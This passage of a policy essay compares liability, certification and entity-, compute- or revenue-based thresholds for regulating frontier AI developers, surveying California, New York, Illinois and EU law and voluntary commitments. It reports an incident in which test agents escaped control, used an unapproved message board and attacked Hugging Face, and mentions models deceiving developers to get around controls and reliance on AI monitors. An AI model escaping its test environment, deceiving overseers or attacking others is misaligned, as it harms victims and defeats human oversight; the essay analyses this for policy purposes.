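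- People harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model cannot sue the developer for damages.
- The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it stops meeting the standards.

Developers might all choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the protection of every company it had certified. Careful developers would then avoid a body that also certified careless ones. But the commission might hesitate to revoke a licence, since doing so would expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once.

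The protection wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball says OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped during a test and defrauded people. Hugging Face could therefore still have sued OpenAI over the July attack.

Certification could achieve more than lawsuits if the standards are good, because it would require precautions before anyone was hurt. But its protection from lawsuits would also give developers less reason to take precautions the standards miss. Suppose a developer would bear half of a $100 billion harm from misuse, mostly through lawsuits, and certification lowers that share to 10%. The $200 million measure would then save the developer only $50 million, so the developer would take it only if the standards required it. The private bodies would therefore have to think of every worthwhile precaution themselves.

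The bargain also depends on developers expecting to lose some lawsuits without it. If courts rarely held them responsible for misuse, the protection would be worth little, and few would pay for audits to become certified.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell concluded that society often needs both liability and regulation. Liability works better when a company knows more about its risks than the government does. Regulation works better when the company could not pay for the harm, or when its victims would be unlikely to sue successfully. Frontier AI seems a clear case for using both, because developers know far more about their models than regulators do, and some possible harms are enormous or hard to trace.

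OpenAI's staff saw an agent using an unapproved message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. No regulator could have written a rule about that message board in advance, but a company that expected to pay for the consequences would have had a reason to investigate. But if a model helped someone start a pandemic, no damages award could cover the harm, so the law would have to require precautions before release.

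Ball considers two softer versions of his proposal that would keep some of the pressure from lawsuits. One would limit full protection to smaller harms, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. The other would have courts presume that a certified developer had been careful, but let victims prove otherwise. Ball warns that fewer companies might join if the protection were weaker. Making certification compulsory would solve that problem, and Congress would not need to offer companies immunity to persuade them to join.

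## Why the rules would cover the largest developers and not small businesses or consumers

If Congress required testing or certification, it would have to define who must comply. The leading proposals would cover only the few developers that train frontier models, not the far larger number of businesses and people who use them.

One reason is that a model's dangerous properties mostly arise in training, and neither a firm that sells a dental booking assistant nor a patient who uses it can see or correct them. The model might even deceive the patient. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that it plainly makes little sense to regulate users when the danger is that a model will blackmail or defraud them.

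Very few companies train frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Companies of this size can afford to comply with the rules. Suppose a testing rule costs $6 million a year in staff and outside evaluators. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1.2% of its revenue to comply, while a start-up with $2 million would need three times its revenue.

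Regulators have few people who understand the technology. The European Union's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, days before the EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit could assign three or four people to each developer if it oversaw ten, but each person would be responsible for almost 280 businesses if it oversaw 10,000 businesses that use AI.

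### Rules on uses, models or companies

A law can define which companies it covers in several ways. Use-based regulation applies to what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants. Model-based regulation applies to models with a certain property, usually the amount of compute used to train them. Entity-based regulation applies to companies based on their size or spending. In a joint paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan think entity-based regulation should be the main approach to frontier risks. Ball later joined the White House's science office.

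Their main example of use-based regulation is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. It covered AI systems whose decisions could have a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as banking and health care, or to opportunities such as jobs. Companies that developed, distributed or used such a system would have had to write a risk management plan and an assessment of the system's effects. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed bills with the same basic design.

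Ball and Ramakrishnan apply the bill's wording to a small business that advertises a job on social media:

1. The bill treats decisions about employment as high-risk.
2. Its definition of a decision includes smaller choices that lead to the final one.
3. The social network's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.
4. The business would therefore plausibly need a plan and an assessment just to post it.

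The same might be true if the owner used a chatbot to help write the job description. A judge could refuse to read the law so literally, but the owner would be relying on that.

The example is flawed because, by the paper's own account, the bill exempted users that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small. A shop with five employees would probably have been exempt. The reasoning works better for a company just above the limit, such as a regional chain of garages, whose managers would know no more than the shopkeeper about how a social network's algorithm works.

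Small costs also add up when a rule covers so many companies. If 100,000 businesses each spent $3,000 a year on the paperwork, they would spend $300 million in total. Ten frontier developers spending $6 million each would spend $60 million, a fifth of that.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect use-based rules to slow the spread of AI, because some companies would avoid it and others would let only senior managers decide how to use it. The researcher Jeffrey Ding has argued that economies gain most from a general-purpose technology when many people experiment with it in their own work.

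### Why compute thresholds age badly

A compute threshold exempts ordinary businesses because only developers train models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. No research had shown that models become dangerous at that threshold, and most supporters defended it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which showed the weakness of this approach. The model had learned to reason at length before answering, and it outperformed every other frontier model in subjects such as mathematics and coding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models in the same subjects, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1. These models also do better when they have longer to think, and a threshold based on training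 compute does not count the compute they use while answering.

A compute threshold can also become too broad. Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million and the price of compute halves every two years. After four years the run costs $25 million, and companies far behind the frontier can exceed the threshold. The sponsors of SB 1047 tried to prevent this by adding a minimum cost of $100 million. But a minimum cost makes the rules more likely to miss a dangerous model, since an efficient developer might build one for less.

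Even measuring training compute is difficult. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate practice problems for it. The total exceeds 10²⁶ only if the operations used to generate the practice problems count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about training runs that fail and restart, and about models that keep learning after release. If states answered such questions differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in another.

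Companies also have a reason to choose whichever answer keeps them below the threshold. After a series of expert workshops in 2023, Toner and Fist compared this to an American rule that makes banks report transactions above $10,000, which many people respond to by splitting a large payment into several smaller ones.

Lawmakers could instead apply the law to developers whose models have a specific dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for that ability. Hassabis's idea of using general benchmarks has less of this problem, because developers like to advertise high scores.

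### Risks that belong to the company

Some of the most serious risks depend on how a company operates, so no test of its models would reveal them. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan write that a developer might guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or secretly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures.

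Combining models can also create risks. One model might be a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, while a much weaker model has that knowledge. Each could pass a safety test by itself, yet the two could be dangerous if the developer ran them together. Many small models working in parallel could also be more dangerous than a single big one, even if none of them crosses a compute threshold.

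OpenAI's accident in July 2026 supports this argument. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the company had left a gap in its test environment's defences and not applied its usual monitors. A duty on the company to contain and monitor its experiments could have covered both failings, which a rule about the models' training compute would have missed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as companies. A mistake in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time. A frontier model is more like the financial product, because its developer keeps running it, changing it and defending it against new attacks.

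As an example of a simple trigger, they suggest that a law cover any company or person that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Lawmakers could choose a different amount, or count only spending on compute. If a company tried to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, courts could treat them as one business, as they already do in banking and labour law. With so few companies at the frontier, this would also be easy to spot.

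They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold because companies change more slowly than models. This is doubtful given how quickly spending has grown since then. Anthropic paid $433 million for compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, so a $1 billion threshold might well have excluded it that year. By the summer of 2026 it was paying $1 billion about every nine days, including the cost of serving customers. If budgets keep growing this quickly, a fixed $1 billion threshold will soon cover companies well behind the frontier. However, legislators can raise a dollar figure more easily than they can define training compute.

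### The thresholds in current law

American law has moved partway towards the entity-based approach. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) based coverage only on models. The law California passed a year later, SB 53 (2025), uses compute to define frontier developers, then reserves its main duties for "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million. The version of New York's RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate uses the same two tests, as does SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU relies on compute, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official copy of the rule that includes the 2026 changes.

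| Law | Status | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; for adapting such a model, at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million | None |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Amended version takes effect in January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties |
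| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect in January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties |
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Enforceable since August 2026 | Over 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | None |

New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to JD Supra. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. When Hochul signed the bill, she complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align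 More Closely with California* reports that the amendments of March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

The EU covers more models because its threshold is ten times lower. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, because many developers keep secret how much compute they use. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that tens of models would exceed the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

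The EU's threshold is flexible, however. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below it as posing systemic risk. A developer above it can argue that its model's capabilities pose no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

### Three firms under these tests

The table applies the tests to three invented firms. Its last row uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative trigger.

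| | Shop that uses a chatbot | Start-up that adapts an open model for $5 million | Developer that spends $2 billion a year on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if a model passed both the compute and cost tests |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if a model used over 10²⁶ operations, but the main duties require revenue over $500 million |
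| EU rules on systemic risk | Not covered | Covered only if it counts as the provider of such a model | Covered if a model used over 10²⁵ operations |
| $1 billion in research spending | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The shop trains no AI models, so it meets none of the tests for coverage. If it operates in the EU, it must still tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that this requirement applied from August 2026, even though the EU delayed other rules.

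It is less clear whether the rules would cover the start-up. The state laws count the original training, so the adapted version is also a frontier model if the open model's original developer used more than 10²⁶ operations. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used that much compute themselves, and $5 million is unlikely to buy it. Illinois leaves out that wording, so a court could conceivably add the original developer's compute to the start-up's. Even then, the start-up would avoid the main duties as long as its revenue stayed below $500 million. In Europe, companies that retrain someone else's model have light transparency duties, according to CSIS.

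The state laws have a gap for developers that spend heavily but have less revenue. Suppose a developer that spends $2 billion is two years old, has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and had $100 million in revenue last year. It would have to report serious incidents and publish some basic facts, but it would not need a safety framework, even though it might be training one of the most capable models in the world. If a large company controlled it, that company's revenue would count too, and the developer would need a framework.

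Revenue is a good measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but it doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous the company's research is. Anthropic's proposal avoids this problem by covering companies that meet either a revenue or a spending threshold, provided they have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. California could make a similar change, since SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

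### Cheap models and open models

The most serious objection to exempting smaller companies is that one of them might build a dangerous model. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models could be "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to confirm this by releasing R1, a highly capable model that reportedly cost only $6 million.

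R1 is a stronger argument against thresholds based on the cost of a single model than against thresholds based on a company's total spending. According to CSIS, the total cost of developing R1 seems to have been much higher than that of the final training run, because hundreds of experiments came first. A Michigan bill is meant to account for this by covering developers that spent over $5 million on a model and over $100 million on all their models in the previous year. Both this bill and Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test would still miss a company whose total spending was low.

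California's legislature acknowledged this risk in SB 53, which states that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. CSIS reports that an earlier draft would have told the attorney general to propose such legislation if the danger appeared, but the legislature dropped that clause. The European Commission can act faster because it can designate a model without waiting for a new law.

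Open models make the problem harder because they are only months behind the most advanced models. Suppose a leading developer finds in January that its new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and adds safeguards before release. If open models are eight months behind, by September anyone might be able to download one with the same ability and remove any safeguards. Strict duties on the leading developer would not prevent this, but they could give the government eight months' warning, though only if the developer had to report what it found.

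Extending the duties to every small business would raise those businesses' costs without stopping a foreign developer from publishing its weights online. It would be more useful to extend them to companies that release the weights of models nearly as capable as those at the frontier, because a developer cannot take weights back once people have copied them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for what to do if dangerous abilities spread widely. They write that strict limits on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They would invest heavily in making power grids, hospitals and other critical systems harder to attack, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think the leading developers would still need special rules, because new abilities would usually appear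 there first.

Smaller developers can also be less careful than the leaders. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, DeepSeek and Mistral both received an F, while Anthropic received a C+. Neither DeepSeek nor Mistral had a model among the three that Epoch AI placed above 10²⁶ operations, so the American state laws may not apply to them. But the grades measure a company's precautions and openness, not how much damage its models could do. A careless developer whose model can do little harm may be less dangerous than a careful one at the frontier. The risk from careless smaller developers grows as their models catch up.

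### Companies just below the line

A sharp threshold may discourage a company from growing past it. Suppose a frontier developer has revenue of $490 million and can win new business worth $20 million. If a quarter of that is profit, it gains $5 million. But the sale would take it over the $500 million threshold, and the new duties would cost $6 million a year. It would do better to turn the business away, or at least delay it until January.

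A fast-growing developer would behave differently. If its revenue doubled from $490 million to $980 million, the same profit margin would bring in more than $120 million, and a $6 million bill would hardly matter. Thresholds therefore seem most likely to deter slow-growing companies just below them, and the leading AI developers are not such companies. The first of the state laws took effect only in January 2026, so there has been little time to see how companies respond.

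A compute threshold is easier to avoid than a revenue threshold. A developer can stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and lose very little, whereas a company that stays small to avoid regulation gives up income every year. Lawmakers can also make a threshold less abrupt by phasing in duties. Illinois gives a developer at least 90 days after it first qualifies as large before it must hire an auditor, and all three states use the previous year's revenue, so a company can anticipate the duties.

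Another benefit of a high threshold, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that it leaves start-ups free to experiment, which reduces the pressure regulation can put on small companies to sell themselves to large ones. This partly answers Thierer and Perault's complaint that paperwork favours the powerful, although a start-up that hopes to reach the frontier must still expect to bear the costs eventually.

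### The case for rules on hiring and lending

Many people who want use-based rules worry about discrimination, disinformation and job losses. Toner and Fist note that these harms do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, so a law about frontier models would neglect them. For example, a bank might use a simple scoring program, built long before ChatGPT, that rejects applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and testing Claude or Gemini for knowledge of biological weapons would not prevent that.

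For this kind of harm, the company using the system is often best able to notice the problem. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, although their incomes and credit records are similar. The lender can find this gap in its own files, but the developer of the underlying model has never seen the applications and may not know that the lender exists. The principle that duties should fall on whoever can see and correct the danger supports rules for lenders as well as frontier developers.

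Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that an impact assessment might be reasonable when a bank uses AI to decide on loans or an insurer uses it to decide on health claims, but they object that HB 1709 went far beyond such decisions. A narrower bill could cover only the final decision to hire someone or grant a loan, and not the earlier advertisement for the job or loan.

The EU regulates both frontier models and risky uses in a single law, and has had trouble with the rules on uses. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted changes that delayed the requirements for "high-risk" systems, and Clancy reports that banks welcomed the delay. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that those requirements demand too much and that the changes only postponed the problem. The EU's trouble is a reason to draft such rules carefully, but it does not show that discrimination by software is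 harmless, or that rules for frontier developers would prevent it.

### What still applies to everyone else

A small firm that is exempt from frontier rules must still obey ordinary law. An American employer may not reject applicants because of their race or sex, whether a manager or a computer program makes the choice. Companies also remain responsible for what they tell customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A shop whose chatbot mistakenly promised a refund could face a similar claim.

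New York's RAISE Act states that its duties add to any others and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. It gives victims no new right to sue, but they can still bring claims that the law already allowed.

Consumers have no duties under any of these frontier laws, though the criminal law still applies to them. The start-up would be exempt from the paperwork about catastrophic risk but would still be responsible for its own carelessness. If it removed the safeguards from its open model and a customer then used the modified model to hurt someone, the victim could sue the start-up for negligence.

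## Whether regulation would improve on leaving the sector alone

Even if developers do too little about safety, a law may make things worse. Until recently people had to argue about this mostly from principle, but by December 2026 they had some evidence. California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, the EU had been able to fine frontier developers since August, and six American companies had set dates for their voluntary commitments.

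### What the laws require

SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report accidents. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains that a developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The National Law Review notes that victims cannot sue under it.

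The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. They may report serious dangers to the attorney general or federal regulators, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed this group. It excludes contractors who run tests, and probably also a data-centre engineer who happens to notice an agent's strange traffic. California's general whistleblower law still covers employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but much risky conduct is legal.

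The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but has no whistleblower protection, CSIS reports. When Governor Hochul signed the law, her office announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, along with a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, and New York's legislators dropped theirs after fierce opposition.

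European law goes further by requiring a developer whose model poses systemic risk to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe.

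### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made what seems to be the first public accusation under SB 53. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with high cyber risk, without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". No court appears to have settled who was right. Because SB 53 holds companies to promises they write themselves, they can dispute what those promises mean.

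The attack on Hugging Face that July was a bigger test, but SB 53 did not apply to it. The state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law blog Regulatory Oversight (2025) explains that losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and that a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only outside testing. Neither definition covered the attack, because OpenAI's agents were being tested and injured nobody.

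An earlier draft of SB 53 might have covered the attack. Late amendments narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and signing SB 53.

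In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had at first opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It now wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. But its definition of an incident is narrow, since a model would have to be capable of getting past another organisation's security and exposing its confidential information.

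California meanwhile turned to older laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws in its heading, but not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

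Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, cites testimony to Congress that gives this reply some support. Evaluators such as METR testified that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them.

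Opponents of new rules can say this lawsuit shows that general law was enough to bring OpenAI to court. Supporters can point to the complaint's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted letters. According to the complaint, OpenAI did admit to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those incidents may have been trivial, and the complaint gives only the state's side. But a company facing an official investigation has less freedom to decide which incidents to mention.

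Other states are also using general law. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a letter in which several attorneys general say OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws. The European Commission has had the power to fine frontier developers for only four months, which is a short time to investigate and penalise a company.

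### Whether any law requires adequate safety

In the summer of 2026, ARI wrote that "no law on the books" requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This is true of the American laws on frontier models. A developer in California could publish a framework with weak safeguards, follow it exactly and still comply fully with the law.

The claim is too strong for Europe, where developers must reduce systemic risks and the Commission can act if it thinks they have not. It may also prove too strong for California if the court agrees that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance. But such a ruling could take years, and it would be more about what OpenAI should have done in July 2026 than about what developers should do with later models.

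ARI would fill the gap with federal minimum standards. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have government examiners assess separately whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. The examiners would work much as the Federal Reserve's teams do at the largest banks. Developers would report confidentially every quarter on how far they had automated their own research. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

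ARI leaves the regulator to define "adequate", so its plan specifies who sets the standard but not how much risk is too much. The plan also forbids the level of safety from falling below what an earlier standard required. This would stop companies from weakening their frameworks one after another, as several did in 2025 and 2026. But some early requirements will probably prove useless, and officials could drop one only after showing that the public would be no less safe.

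### Whether disclosure changes conduct

If American law mostly requires disclosure, its value depends on whether companies behave differently when others can see what they do. The fines are too small to have much effect by themselves. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $4.5 million an hour on compute and infrastructure, so California's maximum fine would equal about 13 minutes of that spending.

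European fines are large enough to give developers a financial reason to comply. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.2 billion. If the Commission had a one in four chance of catching a violation, the expected fine would be $300 million, so a $200 million precaution would cost less than breaking the rule.

Publicity can improve safety without large fines. A 2010 American law required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although a government website already published them. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these mines with others whose owners the law did not cover. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by about 1%.

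Investors can easily compare injuries at two mines, but safety frameworks are harder to compare because they are long and each company words its own differently. California keeps the figures most like a mine's injury record from the public. The quarterly summaries of internal risks are confidential, and from 2027 the state will publish incidents only as anonymised totals, so investors won't be able to tell which developer had them. If the mining study is a guide, naming the companies would change their conduct more than adding another page to their frameworks.

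Even if disclosure does little to change companies' behaviour, it could help governments write better laws. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and twelve other writers (2026), defends SB 53 on this ground. Companies know most about the technology, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives officials ways to check the results. The study concedes that California must still make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack was the kind of event lawmakers needed to know about, but no one reported it under the law.

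### The voluntary route in December 2026

The White House Accord of 29 September is the broadest voluntary arrangement. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and explains that "super intelligence" in the accord just means AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

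The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. They are set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

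The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline without anyone having audited it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The brokerage regulator that Hassabis took as his model, by contrast, has federal oversight.

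Embedded evaluators can see more than either an auditor on a short contract or a standards body. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as its employees have, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

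An assessor working inside OpenAI in late May might have learned of the agents' unapproved message board weeks before the attack, but only if its agreed scope covered internal tests. METR now works inside both companies, so it could notice if one neglected a precaution that the other took. But it depends on both for access, and either could presumably decline to renew the arrangement after a harsh report.

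| Arrangement | Who can check | Who can stop a release | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State officials, and anyone who reads the published documents | Only the developer | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission, within Europe | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | Only the developer | No legal penalty |
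| Planned standards body | The body itself, without government oversight | Only the developer, unless members agree otherwise | Whatever the members agree |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Six METR staff, and others with less access | Only the developer | METR can publish, with narrow redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Four groups, each within an agreed scope | Only the developer | They can publish, subject to redactions and requests for delay |

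Voluntary arrangements give outsiders more access to developers than the law does. No California official has access close to what METR's staff have at Anthropic. But voluntary commitments are much weaker than the law on consequences, because the worst that can follow a broken promise is bad publicity.

Voluntary commitments also depend partly on the threat of a law. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that leading developers saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". After the accord, the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If Congress ruled out regulation for good, companies would have less reason to keep these commitments, so a purely voluntary system would probably achieve less than the 2026 results suggest.

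### What compliance costs

CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. They should therefore add little to a leading developer's costs. If a company hired 40 people at $500,000 a year each to write frameworks, file reports and deal with officials, it would spend $20 million a year, about 0.05% of what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate.

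Delaying a model's release costs a developer far more than paperwork does. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 15%, or $500 million a month. A 30-day review before release would postpone $500 million of revenue, 25 times the cost of the 40 staff. Customers would also lose a month's use of the better model. Opponents' warnings about cost are therefore a much stronger argument against compulsory review than against the laws now in place.

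There is good evidence that a badly aimed rule can do serious damage. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined about four million apps in Google's store and found that the EU's 2018 privacy law led about a third of them to disappear and cut the number of new ones by half. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but the paper concluded that consumers lost a lot of useful software. The privacy law applies to a student's first app as well as to Google. The frontier AI laws exempt small firms from their main duties, so they should avoid most of this damage.

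### Whether regulators know enough

A regulator needs a great deal of expertise to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, though little to check that the company has published a document. Governments, including the EU with its 36-person unit, do not have enough people who can judge safeguards. In America, President Trump's June order on frontier models gave no role to CAISI, the government's testing office, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. One analyst told Axios that developers "have economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", which was another reason for the government to be able to test models itself.

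ARI accepts that there is no healthy market for private auditors today, so its blueprint would have the government carry out every examination at first. Accredited private firms would join later, in areas where the regulator had certified that enough of them were competent. Even then, the government would keep doing some examinations itself to check whether the private firms were doing good work.

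This is sensible, but it depends on the government hiring people the developers also want. A duty to meet adequate standards would be mostly symbolic until the government hired them. Disclosure laws can work with fewer experts in the meantime, particularly if outsiders such as the Midas Project help find breaches.

### Releases blocked without a rule

Opponents worry that officials with power over releases will use it arbitrarily or to punish companies they dislike. In June 2026 the government showed that it already had much of that power. Trump's 2 June order on voluntary model-sharing stated that it created no licensing or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. But ten days later, the government imposed its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. By August, ARI said, the administration was "regularly preventing frontier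 model releases based on unspecified criteria".

Officials disagreed about how far to go. The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, describes three camps, citing Politico's anonymous sources. One favoured innovation, another wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos, and the third preferred voluntary sharing. Companies could hardly predict a decision that depended on which camp had the president's attention at the time.

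A statute could require the government to give reasons, apply published criteria and defend its decision in court. Officials could still apply good criteria in bad faith. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that even early access to models under the June order could be open to abuse. But without a statute, developers would still face export controls and phone calls from the White House. On this point, a clear law looks better than no law, even to someone who trusts the government very little.

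### Regulatory capture

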